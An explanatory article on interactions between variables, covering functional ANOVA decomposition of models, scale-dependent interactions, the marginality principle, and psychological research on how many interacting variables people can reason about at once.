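# Interactions between variables: what people can follow, and how the effect of each variable in a complex model is explained

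## What is an interaction, and what does it do to the effect of one variable?

In statistics and machine learning, two variables interact when the effect of one on an outcome changes with the value of the other. For example, a medicine that helps most patients may do nothing, or do harm, in patients who also take a second medicine. Interactions are a large part of why predictive models are hard to explain, since the natural way to describe a model is to go through its variables one at a time. Psychologists have found that people lose track of interactions at about four variables. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods to isolate the effect of a single variable in a model too complicated to read.

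A model here is a function that takes in facts about a case, such as a patient's age and medicines, and returns a number, such as a risk of stroke. Each fact is a variable (called a "feature" in machine-learning papers). Some models are short formulas. Others are neural networks, or collections of hundreds of decision trees, that a computer fits to data and that nobody could usefully write out.

An additive model's output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each variable. Linear regression in its simplest form is additive. For example, it might add a fixed number of points for each year of age and another fixed number for each unit of blood pressure. A generalized additive model replaces the straight lines with curves, but each curve still depends on only one variable. In both models, a given change in one variable changes the output by the same amount whatever the values of the other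 variables, so each variable's effect can be described separately without losing any information.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables that have to be considered together. If medicine X weakens medicine Y, the interaction has order two. If X weakens Y only in patients over seventy, then X, Y and age form an interaction of order three, and a table of any two of them would miss part of the pattern.

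Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* contrasts two routes to an explanation. One is to build the model from simple components so that a person can read it as it stands, and the other is to take a finished function apart from the top down. Most methods in this field are post-hoc, meaning that they compute an explanation from a model after training. A local explanation covers one prediction (why did this patient get a score of 60?), while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. A local and a global explanation can both be correct and still seem to contradict each other, even in a very small example.

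### Two medicines

Suppose a model predicts a patient's health score from two yes-or-no variables, whether the patient takes medicine X and whether they take medicine Y. The four combinations are equally common.

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | 50 | 60 |
| With X | 70 | 60 |

X adds 20 points for a patient who does not take Y and nothing for a patient who does. Y adds 10 points without X and subtracts 10 with X. Half of the patients are in each situation, so the average effect of Y is zero. The statement "Y has no effect on the score" is therefore true only of the average, because Y changes every patient's score by 10 points. The average effect of X is 10 points, although its effect on any one patient is either 20 points or zero.

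No additive model can produce this table. If the separate gains simply added up, a patient on both medicines would score 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. The actual score is 60, and the missing 20 points are the interaction in its rawest form. A regression with a product term fits the table exactly:

score = 50 + 20·X + 10·Y − 20·X·Y

Here X and Y are each 1 for patients who take that medicine and 0 for those who do not. The coefficient of Y is now +10, although Y's average effect is zero, because the coefficient is the effect of Y when X is 0. The main effect of a variable is its effect averaged over the values of the other variables. People confuse the two often enough that *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* recommends reminding readers, whenever a paper prints such an equation, that its lower-order coefficients are not main effects.

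### Splitting the score into parts

So "the effect of Y" can be +10 or 0 for the same four numbers. *Functional Decomposition* points out that if the parts only have to add up to the output, someone can even set both main effects to zero and assign everything to the interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives four versions of one function of two yes-or-no variables. The interaction looks like a logical AND in one version and a logical OR in another, and the main effects change to match. All four versions return identical outputs, but a reader who took any one at face value would draw conclusions about the effects that the other three contradict.

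The usual remedy is the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance), which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces to work by Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. It writes a function of p variables as

f(x₁, …, xₚ) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

with one term for every group of variables. When the variables are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others, a simple recipe fixes every term. The constant f₀ is the average output over all cases. For the main effect of a variable, hold it at a given value, average the output over everything else, and subtract the constant. For a pair, hold both variables, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two main effects. Larger groups follow the same rule: average over the variables outside the group, then subtract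 every term that belongs to a smaller group inside it.

In the example, the constant is (50 + 70 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 60. Patients on X average 65 and patients off it average 55, so the main effect of X is +5 for patients on X and −5 for patients off it. Patients average 60 whether they are on Y or not, so the main effect of Y is zero. The interaction is what remains of each score after subtracting the constant and both main effects.

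| Case | Constant | Main effect of X | Main effect of Y | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 50 |
| X alone | 60 | +5 | 0 | +5 | 70 |
| Y alone | 60 | −5 | 0 | +5 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | +5 | 0 | −5 | 60 |

(The 10-point average effect of X is the distance between −5 and +5.)

Each part except the constant averages to zero, and no two parts are correlated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. This is where the method gets its name. The four scores have a variance of 50. The main effect of X accounts for 25, the main effect of Y for none, and the interaction for the other 25. Half of the variation in the score therefore can't be attributed to either variable alone, and Y affects the score only through the interaction.

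The interaction column is +5 for patients on exactly one medicine and −5 for patients on none or both, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". Lengerich and colleagues show that AND and OR both reduce to this pattern, with opposite signs, once the main effects are removed. For two independent yes-or-no variables whose values are equally common, every interaction has this pattern, and only its size and sign can vary. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) obtain the same result for any number of such variables in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. Every interaction is a multiple of a function that equals +1 when an even number of its variables are switched on and −1 when an odd number are.

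Functional ANOVA is a well-motivated convention, but it is not the only one. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* also describes the anchored decomposition, which measures every effect from one reference case instead of from the average. With "neither medicine" as the reference, X contributes 20, Y contributes 10 and the interaction subtracts 20 for patients on both, as in the regression. Neither version is more accurate. A doctor with an untreated patient wants the anchored figure for Y, while a health service considering giving Y to everyone wants the average.

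The average effect of Y also depends on who is in the population. If only a quarter of patients took X, it would be ¾ × 10 − ¼ × 10 = +5, and if three quarters did, it would be −5, even though neither medicine had changed. This is why Lengerich and colleagues insist that effects make sense only together with a distribution of the data. The recipe above also relies on the inputs being independent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that when inputs are correlated, the parts are only "hierarchically orthogonal", which means that an interaction is sure to be uncorrelated with the effects of subsets of its own variables, but not with the other effects.

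### How many effects there can be

Two variables can have three effects: two main effects and one interaction. In general, there can be one effect for each non-empty group of variables, so p variables can have 2ᵖ − 1 effects, and each added variable roughly doubles the number. Ten variables can have 1,023 effects, made up of 10 main effects, 45 interactions between pairs, 120 between triples and 848 that involve four or more variables. (*Functional Decomposition* gives 90 pairs and 720 triples, which counts each pair twice and each triple six times.) Twenty variables can have more than a million effects.

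A model can contain interactions that nobody deliberately included. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) notes that tree-based models contain interactions implicitly, in their successive splits. If a tree splits patients by X and then splits only one of the two branches by Y, the effect of Y depends on X, even without a product term. A tree ten splits deep can contain an interaction of order ten.

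In their work on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues find that main effects and pairs are often enough to reconstruct a model's output well. Both are easy to plot, since a line plot shows a main effect and a heatmap shows a pair. Schmid (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, observes that research on interpretable models mostly stops at pairs and treats anything of higher order as the less interpretable remainder. However, main effects and pairs are not always enough, and an effect of order five can be large even though nobody can plot it.

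### Interactions that come and go with the scale

Whether two variables interact can depend on the units of the output. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100 km car journey. Accelerating from 40 to 50 km/h adds as much speed as accelerating from 60 to 70 km/h, so the benefit measured in km/h does not depend on the starting speed. But the first increase shortens the journey by 30 minutes and the second by about 14, so the benefit measured in travel time does depend on the starting speed.

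Variables also interact when their effects multiply. If one variable doubles an output and another triples it, an output of 10 becomes 20 with the first, 30 with the second and 60 with both. The second variable therefore adds 20 without the first and 40 with it. The interaction disappears when the output is put on a log scale, because tripling then adds log 3 in both cases.

Real data can show interactions of opposite sign on the two scales. Teaching slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2017) give the risk of lung cancer per 10,000 people as 11 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 67 for non-smokers with it, 95 for smokers without it and 450 for smokers with it. If the extra risks added, the last group's risk would be 151, so the two exposures seem to reinforce each other strongly. If the risks multiplied, it would be about 579, so they seem to dampen each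 other a little. There is a scale between the plain one and the logarithm on which smoking and asbestos do not interact. Epidemiologists have long argued over whether to report interactions on the plain or the logarithmic scale, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) goes through the arguments on both sides.

This often happens in models that output probabilities, because many of them add up contributions in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) and convert the total to a probability at the end. Suppose two variables each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from an even chance. The first one switched on raises the probability from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it from 88% to 98%. The variables don't interact in the log-odds, but they interact strongly in the probability, only because the same change in log-odds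 moves a probability less when it is already near 100%. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales among the situations where interactions appear or disappear in this way.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that only a crossover interaction, where one variable changes the direction of the other's effect, survives every monotonic rescaling, that is, every change of units that keeps the order of the values. He imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than in another, judging by their share of correct answers. The experimenter wants to measure the quality of the stored memory, and the share of correct answers rises with that quality along an unknown curve. Loftus drew four possible curves. The interaction remains under two of them, disappears under the third, and reverses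 under the fourth, so that forgetting is slower in the condition where it had looked faster.

The interaction between the two medicines is of this durable kind, because Y raises the score from 50 to 60 without X and lowers it from 70 to 60 with X. Any rescaling that preserves order leaves one of these a rise and the other a fall, so the effects of Y can never become equal. This can be hard to see on a graph with Y on the horizontal axis, where the lines for patients on and off X meet at 60 without crossing. With X on the horizontal axis, the lines for patients on and off Y do cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore look at both plots before they classify an interaction, and they add a borderline class for lines that touch without crossing in either plot. The interaction would have been in that class if patients on both medicines had scored 70. Y would then have had no effect with X, and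 the classification would have depended on patients scoring exactly the same with both medicines as with X alone, which real data can hardly establish.

Few researchers seem to know that changing the scale of the outcome can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed plots of made-up results to 100 psychology students and faculty members, and only four recognised which interaction was removable. Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they could class only four as crossovers, which a change of scale cannot remove. The problem is milder for someone explaining a trained model than for a psychologist, because the model's output is known exactly and there is no hidden quantity behind it. But they still have to choose between explaining a probability and explaining its log-odds, and an interaction can be present on one scale and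 absent on the other.

### Reading main effects on their own

Statisticians have a rule, called the marginality principle, against interpreting the main effect of a variable by itself when that variable takes part in an interaction, and against fitting a model that includes an interaction but leaves out its main effects. The name comes from Nelder (1977), who in *A Reformulation of Linear Models* called main effects "marginal" to their interaction because they are the row and column averages of the same table. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, quoted in *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data*, called trying to interpret a main effect in the presence of an interaction "an exercise in fatuity".

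Leaving out an interaction can make even an ordinary analysis misleading. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* cites a medical meta-analysis that had reported a trend over time. A re-analysis with interaction terms suggested that the trend might reflect an interaction between time and the patients' average age, which the original model had ignored.

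Nelder also held that models with a real interaction and a main effect of exactly zero are "of no practical interest". Medicine Y is such a case only because exactly half of the patients take X. Nelder seems right on this point, because the zero is a fact about the population and a doctor can learn nothing about the medicine from it. The average is still useful to a health service that must give Y to everyone or to no one and cannot check who takes X, because it shows that the choice makes no difference to the mean score.

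Another reason not to treat the principle as a law is that which terms count as lower-order depends on the scale of measurement, which is often arbitrary. Morris, van Smeden and Pham (2023) show this in *The marginality principle revisited* and caution against using the principle as a recipe regardless of context. If we replace the variable "takes Y" with "takes exactly one medicine" in the example of the two medicines, the score can be written as 60, plus or minus 5 for X, plus or minus 5 for the new variable, and the model is additive. Relabelling the inputs has removed a crossover that no rescaling of the output could remove, although we still have to look at both medicines to find the new variable's value for a given patient.

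## How many interacting variables can a person reason about at once?

People with practice in reading data can usually follow an interaction among three variables. They make more mistakes with four, and with five they did no better than guessing in the main experiment on the question. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain concluded from that experiment that a person can relate at most about four variables at once.

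### The bar-graph experiment

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students from psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data they would see. Each problem paired a bar graph of invented results with an incomplete description, and the participant had to choose the wording that made the description match the graph. The graphs covered six everyday topics, and every variable had only two values.

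One topic was cakes, which could be fresh or frozen and chocolate or carrot. A two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. If the cakes can also be iced or plain, a description of the three-way interaction has to include whether icing makes the gap between carrot and chocolate larger or smaller. If they can also be rich or low-fat, a description of the four-way interaction has to include how richness changes the effect of icing. Halford described the four-way problems as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars" in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

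In the example of the two medicines, X changes the effect of Y from +10 points to −10, a change of −20. If this happens only in patients under seventy, and Y adds 10 points for every older patient with or without X, then X changes the effect of Y by −20 in younger patients and by zero in older ones. The three-way interaction is the difference between those two changes. With a fourth variable, a person would have to calculate the three-way interaction twice, once for each value of that variable, and compare the results. Each added variable doubles the number of scores, from 4 with two variables to 8 with three, 16 with four and 32 with five.

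Halford's team chose interactions because they are hard to simplify. People usually handle a complicated task by grouping its parts or taking them one at a time. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as one step. Participants can't simplify an interaction as easily, because no single part of the graph shows it.

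A graph with more variables also has more bars and needs a longer description, and either could make the problem harder even if there were no limit on how many variables people can reason about. The researchers therefore matched the number of bars and kept the amount of text about equal. They compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, with eight bars in total on each side, and a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, with sixteen on each side.

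Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they performed at chance level on a five-way interaction. The confidence ratings they gave after each problem also fell as the interactions became more complex. After the harder problems, some said they had lost track or "kept losing information". One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

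The participants' task was easier in one respect than studying a trained model, because the researchers had already picked out the interacting variables and written most of the description. The experiment also doesn't show that people are reliable below the limit, and many people misread graphs with only two variables.

### Relations and stored items

The experiment grew out of a theory that Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) set out in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They proposed that the load of a mental step depends on how many variables a person has to relate to one another in that step. They call this number relational complexity and distinguish it from the number of items a person has to remember.

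Mental arithmetic involves both storage and processing. Someone adding 79 and 86 may have to store a partial result for later. Working out 9 + 6 is processing, because both digits constrain the answer. The two are partly separate, since people can often reason just as well while holding a few items in memory.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate relational complexity with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, a person has to relate two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to people with plenty of money, there are three. Hunger could add a fourth if it makes people spend freely except when they are very poor. A person then can't tell how hunger affects the choice without knowing how much money there is.

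On this theory, the load of a task comes from its most complex step, and its total size matters less. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each one is easy. An additive model with twenty variables should therefore be tedious to read but not especially hard, because a reader can look up each contribution separately and add it to a running total. A model with five variables could be much harder if all five interact.

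Language can impose the same kind of load. Halford, Wilson and Phillips give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", in which a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. *Relational processing and working memory capacity in comprehension of relative clause sentences* (Andrews, Birney and Halford, 2006) applied relational complexity to sentences of this general type.

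To decide how many variables a problem requires someone to consider together, Halford, Wilson and Phillips test whether it can be split into relations between fewer variables without losing information. Suppose that John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and that Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but the place depends only on the game. The facts can therefore be split into two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played, and joining the lists gives back exactly the original facts. Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. Joining the lists would then give the false result that John played soccer at the school. The place now depends jointly on the game and the person, as the health score depends jointly on X and Y, so all three variables have to be considered together.

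### Chunking and segmentation

People do understand things that involve more than four variables. The theory explains this with two techniques, chunking and segmentation.

Chunking means treating several variables as one unit. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number and combine it with other things. Similarly, physicists can define acceleration from speed and time, and then force from mass and acceleration, without relating more than four variables in one step. While variables are chunked, a person can't use the relations between them. To work out how speed changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks, the person has to go back to treating speed, distance and time as three variables.

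A doctor might similarly think of a patient on both medicines as being on "combination therapy", with a score of 60. This is one fact to remember instead of two, and it is easy to combine with the patient's age or blood pressure. But the doctor has to split the chunk back into the two medicines to see that stopping Y would raise the score to 70 while stopping X would leave it at 60.

Chunks also take time to learn, because people must repeatedly encounter the same elements together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips regard a supply of good chunks as a large part of expertise. Researchers who want to measure the limit therefore use unfamiliar combinations, which people haven't had a chance to learn as chunks.

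Segmentation means breaking a task into steps and doing them one after another. It works well when the person already knows the steps. Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this frustrating. If x is tomorrow and the days are numbered from Sunday as 1, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. This reduces to x + 2 = 6, so tomorrow is day 4, Wednesday.

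Halford, Wilson and Phillips attribute the difference to planning in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to commentaries on the theory. Anyone who has learned algebra knows the steps for the equation, none of which relates more than three numbers. Someone given the puzzle in words has to invent the steps, which requires first seeing how all the parts are related. So the people who most need to break a problem into steps may be unable to work out how, unless someone teaches them a method.

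### Three variables or four?

The figure of four is ambiguous because Halford and his co-authors counted the outcome as a variable in 1998 but not in 2005. By the 1998 count, an experiment with two factors relates three variables, so a person who can relate four should be able to understand a three-way interaction but nothing higher.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips supported this with a survey of academic staff and graduate students, who named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten named a two-way interaction, fourteen a three-way and six a four-way. Halford and his colleagues took the most common answer, three-way, as a sign that people can relate four variables, counting the outcome.

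In 2005, Halford and his co-authors counted four variables in a four-way interaction, leaving out the outcome. The earlier count includes the outcome, which would make five variables, one more than the theory allows. The wording of the cake problems may explain the discrepancy. The descriptions treated "people prefer fresh cakes to frozen cakes" as a single fact, which merges the outcome with the first variable. Participants then had to relate four things: this preference, flavour, icing and richness.

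On this reading, the two counts agree only because some of the information was already chunked in the descriptions. A person who looks at sixteen bars without such a description might reach the limit at a three-way interaction. Since the order of an interaction counts only the inputs, the limit is order four in the 2005 result, where people had the descriptions, and order three in the 1998 theory.

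*What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* (2009) later added to the confusion by describing the bar-graph experiment as showing that adults can recognise about four interactions. The experiment varied the number of variables within an interaction, not the number of interactions. Three variables can have four interactions, one for each of the three pairs and one for all three together.

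### A partial replication with students

In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 86 college students cake problems based on the 2005 experiment. The students rated their prior knowledge of interactions low, at about 3 on a nine-point scale, so they first worked through examples and practice problems with feedback. Each student then solved two problems of every type. The graphs and descriptions stayed on the screen until the student answered.

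| Type of problem | Bars | Students with both correct | One correct | Neither correct | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 75 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 65 | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 63 | 18 | 5 | 52 |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 50 | 23 | 13 | 65 |

The students did worse whenever they had to relate more variables, even though the number of bars was the same. This confirms the drop in performance from three-way to four-way interactions, this time in a larger group with much less expertise.

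The students still answered 72% of the four-way problems correctly, compared with 84% of the matched three-way problems. Guessing among four options would have given about 25%. The drop from two-way to three-way problems was about as large as the drop from three-way to four-way, with the odds of a correct answer a little more than twice as high on the simpler problems in each case. So accuracy declined gradually up to four variables. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their experiment neither supports nor contradicts the sudden failure at five, which is the most striking part of the 2005 result.

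The main question was whether a warm-up exercise would help. Half of the students first completed analogies between distant subjects, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to what?", while the others only judged whether finished analogies were valid. The students who completed analogies were faster on the four-way problems, taking 60 seconds instead of 70, but no more accurate. In that group, 24 of 42 students solved both problems, compared with 26 of 44 in the other group.

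### Memory for items and memory for links

Psychologists have found similar numbers in studies of memory. In 1956 George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks, where a chunk may be a digit, a letter or a familiar word. Later researchers lowered the estimate. Nelson Cowan, who has reviewed much of this work, puts the limit at three to five chunks when people cannot rehearse the items or group them further.

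Cowan's limit and Halford's may not be the same, although Halford, Wilson and Phillips treated them as the same up to a point. They argued that a chunk and a variable are both independent units that can carry any amount of information, and they took their estimate of four partly from studies of how many items people can recall or scan at once. Relying on those studies is hard to reconcile with their insistence that storage and processing are partly distinct. The bar-graph experiment is better evidence for their theory than the memory studies are, because it varied how many variables people had to relate while keeping the amount of material about the same.

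Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, offers a way to connect the two limits. He argues that working memory, the small store of information people are using at the moment, has a limited capacity for temporary bindings, which are links between items and their current places or roles. In two experiments, people remembered lists of words and then had to recall one word picked at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word belonged where.

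Similarly, a participant studying a four-way interaction might work out all the differences between bars correctly and then forget which difference belonged to iced cakes and which to plain ones. The graph would still be in view, but the participant would have to remember the differences. This fits the participants' complaints about losing information. Oberauer's experiments used lists of words, though, so they support this explanation of the errors but not any particular limit on the number of variables.

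### How firm is the limit?

Only 30 people took part in the 2005 experiment, and its result for five variables is the one that most needs repeating. With so few people, researchers could easily miss a modest ability to do better than chance. Graphing a five-way interaction of two-valued variables also takes 32 bars, so a comparison with chance can't by itself show how much of the difficulty came from relating the variables and how much from reading the graph.

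The format of the task may also affect how many variables people can reason about at once. According to *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, it is well established that people can interpret the same information very differently depending on how a graph presents it. *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* (2020) notes that researchers have not agreed on the best way to graph data. A better display might let more people follow a four-way interaction, and perhaps a five-way one.

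Halford, Wilson and Phillips give evidence that relational complexity can explain why a problem is harder in one format than in another. In a study by Andrews and Halford, young children found it easier to build a tower of coloured blocks from clues such as "red above green" than to predict which of two blocks would end up higher. A child can build the tower using one clue at a time but has to combine two clues to make the prediction. When the researchers equalised the number of relations in each decision, building was no longer easier.

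Another of Du and Sun's experiments shows that how hard a problem is depends on the steps people take to solve it. They asked 220 students to put letters in order, without making notes, using statements about which letter ranked above which. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, even though Du and Sun class the four-letter problems as requiring people to relate four variables. The students could have built up the order by inserting one letter at a time. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips analyse longer orderings in this way, as steps that each relate at most three items.

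This flexibility led the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone to object that chunking and segmentation are loopholes. If someone copes with six variables, a defender of the theory can reply that the person must have chunked some of them. Halford, Wilson and Phillips answered that people cannot process interacting variables separately, and that this gives an objective way to count them. They also said they had predicted effects of complexity on several tasks, including balance-scale problems, before anyone observed those effects. They accepted that a researcher first needs a model of how people perform the task, supported by other evidence.

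The answer is fairly convincing for interactions, because the data determine which variables must be considered together, but less so for everyday problems, where nobody knows in advance which chunks a person has. Even in the bar-graph experiment, the count of four depends on the assumption that participants treated a preference as one unit.

Two other commentators, Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle, doubted that people need to combine so much information. Animals and children who have learned to choose A over B, B over C and so on will often choose B over D without further training, seemingly by following simple serial rules. Halford, Wilson and Phillips agreed that people use an undemanding method whenever one works. Their theory applies to tasks where no such method works, such as interpreting an interaction.

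Sweller, who wrote the days-of-the-week puzzle, also found that the number of interacting elements is a good measure of difficulty. But he stressed that this number depends on a person's expertise, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips agreed. A cardiologist may see one familiar pattern where a student sees five separate measurements, so the same model could be within the cardiologist's limit and beyond the student's.

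Their 1998 paper describes four as a "soft limit" that varies between people and can change with age and physical state. The answers in their survey, which ranged from two-way to four-way, also suggest that the limit varies. The experiment tested what people can work out from a graph and a sentence, so Halford went well beyond it when he said in 2005 that four dimensions are the most that humans can conceive of. Mathematicians routinely reason about spaces with many more dimensions by writing equations.

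### Working beyond four variables

Pencil and paper remove some of the difficulty. Anyone who can subtract can calculate a five-way interaction from 32 scores by subtracting them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs to get 8, and continuing until one number is left, after 31 subtractions. This is segmentation with a written record, and each step involves only two numbers and their difference. But the final number is a chunk in Halford's sense. It gives the size of the interaction without showing which patients gain and which lose, so the person has to go back to the 32 scores to find out.

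Ten variables can have 1,023 effects, alone or in combination, and 638 of these involve five or more variables. A computer can calculate and list all the effects in a trained model, and a person can look up any one of them. But judging by the bar-graph experiment, few people could take in even one of the 638 as a whole.

People who can neither chunk a problem nor break it up may solve a simpler version of it instead. Halford, Wilson and Phillips compare this to running an experiment with three factors and then analysing only two at a time. The experimenter would find every main effect and pairwise interaction, and miss only the three-way interaction. Most conclusions would still be correct. Halford warned in the University of Queensland statement that workers who simplify a task in this way may make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual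 ways.

When a person simplifies by ignoring interactions, how much they miss depends on how much of the output comes from those interactions. In the example of the two medicines, they would miss half of the variation in the score.

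## Why do people misread interactions between only two variables?

People often misread interactions between two variables, even though Halford's experiments suggest that they can follow interactions among up to about four. Some people add the two effects together as if the variables worked independently. Others overlook one variable, especially when reading a graph.

### Adjusting an estimate one cue at a time

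Psychologists who study judgment use the word "cue" for each variable that a person takes into account. In *The Additive Judge*, Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003) proposed that people who think a judgment through consider the cues one at a time. They start with a rough estimate, adjust it up or down for the first cue, adjust it again for the second, and so on. If the size of each adjustment depends only on the current cue, the final estimate is a sum, even if the person never decided to add.

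This procedure fails when cues interact. In the example of the two medicines, a doctor has to add 10 points for Y if the patient does not take X and subtract 10 if the patient does, so the doctor has to keep the first cue in mind while dealing with the second. *Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) argues that this places an extra load on working memory. With two cues, the load is modest and the doctor could probably manage it. On this hypothesis, people go wrong because the procedure they normally use has no step for checking one cue against another.

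Karlsson and her co-authors tested the idea by asking 80 students to judge how poisonous some fictitious bugs were. The bugs differed in their legs, nose, spots and rear colour. Each of these four cues had two values, which made 16 possible bugs. For one group of students the cues added, so that a bug's toxicity was 50 plus 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the cues it had. For the other group they multiplied:

toxicity = 51 + 0.0009875 × e^(4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄)

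Each C is 1 if the bug has that cue and 0 if not. Under this rule, the most important cue adds about 0.05 to the toxicity when no other cue is present, and about 21 when the other three are present.

The students judged 11 of the bugs 20 times each, and after each of these 220 judgments they saw the correct figure, with a little random error added. Then, without feedback, they judged all 16 bugs, including the most and least toxic, which they had never seen. The typical (root mean square) error was 2.55 in the additive group and 5.30 in the multiplicative group.

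This comparison exaggerates the difference. Both groups trained on bugs with toxicities from 51 to 59, but the most toxic bug had a toxicity of 60 under the additive rule and 72.75 under the multiplicative one. A student who judged every other bug perfectly and rated that one 59 would have had an error of 0.25 in the additive group and 3.44 in the multiplicative group. The multiplicative group also had less to learn from, because eight of its eleven training bugs had toxicities between 51.0 and 51.4.

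The order of the students' ratings is better evidence. On average, the multiplicative group rated the most toxic bug below a milder bug from training, which had a toxicity of 59. The more toxic bug had an additional poisonous feature but was otherwise identical. Anyone who had learned the direction of each cue's effect would have rated the more toxic bug higher, whether they added the effects or multiplied them.

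### Judging from remembered cases

Karlsson and her co-authors concluded that these students were relying on exemplar memory. People who judge this way remember individual cases and estimate a new one from those it resembles, without working out a rule. In the researchers' model, the estimate is a weighted average of the remembered toxicities. A remembered bug that matches the new one exactly has a weight of 1, and each cue on which the two differ multiplies the weight by some fraction.

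If that fraction is one tenth, the model gives about 57.5 for the bug with a true toxicity of 59, because a remembered case matches it exactly. It gives only about 54 for the most toxic bug, which has no exact match. An average of remembered values cannot exceed the highest of them, so a person who judges this way cannot extrapolate. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the multiplicative group's judgments, compared with 49% for an adding rule. In the additive group, the adding rule accounted for 95% and the model for 90%.

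So the students in the multiplicative group seem to have given up on finding a rule, and were not simply adding where they should have multiplied. A doctor could similarly memorize the scores for all four combinations of two medicines, and be right about every patient, without noticing that the medicines interfere with each other. Memorizing would not work for a model with ten yes-or-no variables, which has 1,024 combinations.

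The same researchers developed the idea into a "division of labor" hypothesis in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment* (2008). They proposed that people work out explicit rules when effects add, and rely on memory for cases (exemplar memory) to handle interactions and other complications. Three experiments showed the expected shift between the two methods. In *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008) call exemplar memory a back-up system. Their subtitle, phrased as a question, suggests that people do not switch to it automatically.

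The evidence that working memory causes the difficulty is mixed. In the 2003 experiment, students also judged the bugs while listening to a list of words and counting those that named living things. The researchers expected this to disrupt adding more than remembering, which would push the additive group towards exemplar memory. Errors rose slightly in both groups, to 2.74 and 5.70, but neither group clearly changed its method.

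In *Learning from experience in nonlinear environments*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) found a clearer sign that memory matters. They asked people to estimate the probability of success in a competition, which required combining information nonlinearly. People who learned only who had won, or how competitors had ranked, did not improve. Those who saw the correct probabilities improved modestly, and a group with a memory aid did substantially better. People also learned to estimate more accurately when the researchers restructured the task so that adding gave the right answer.

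### Why adding often works

People have little reason to stop adding, because it is often accurate enough. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer described a production line with four independent steps, each with its own risk of error, and asked for the probability of at least one error. The correct method is to multiply the four chances of avoiding an error and subtract the result from 1. With risks of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, this gives 7.8%, while adding the risks gives 8%. Adding is inaccurate when the risks are large. Four risks of 25% add up to 100%, but the true probability is 68%.

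In three experiments, Juslin and colleagues found that people partly understood how the risks should combine, but could do the multiplication only in the simplest cases. Instead, people used various additive shortcuts, which were surprisingly accurate. However, an additive shortcut can be very inaccurate when one variable reverses the effect of another, as medicine X does with medicine Y.

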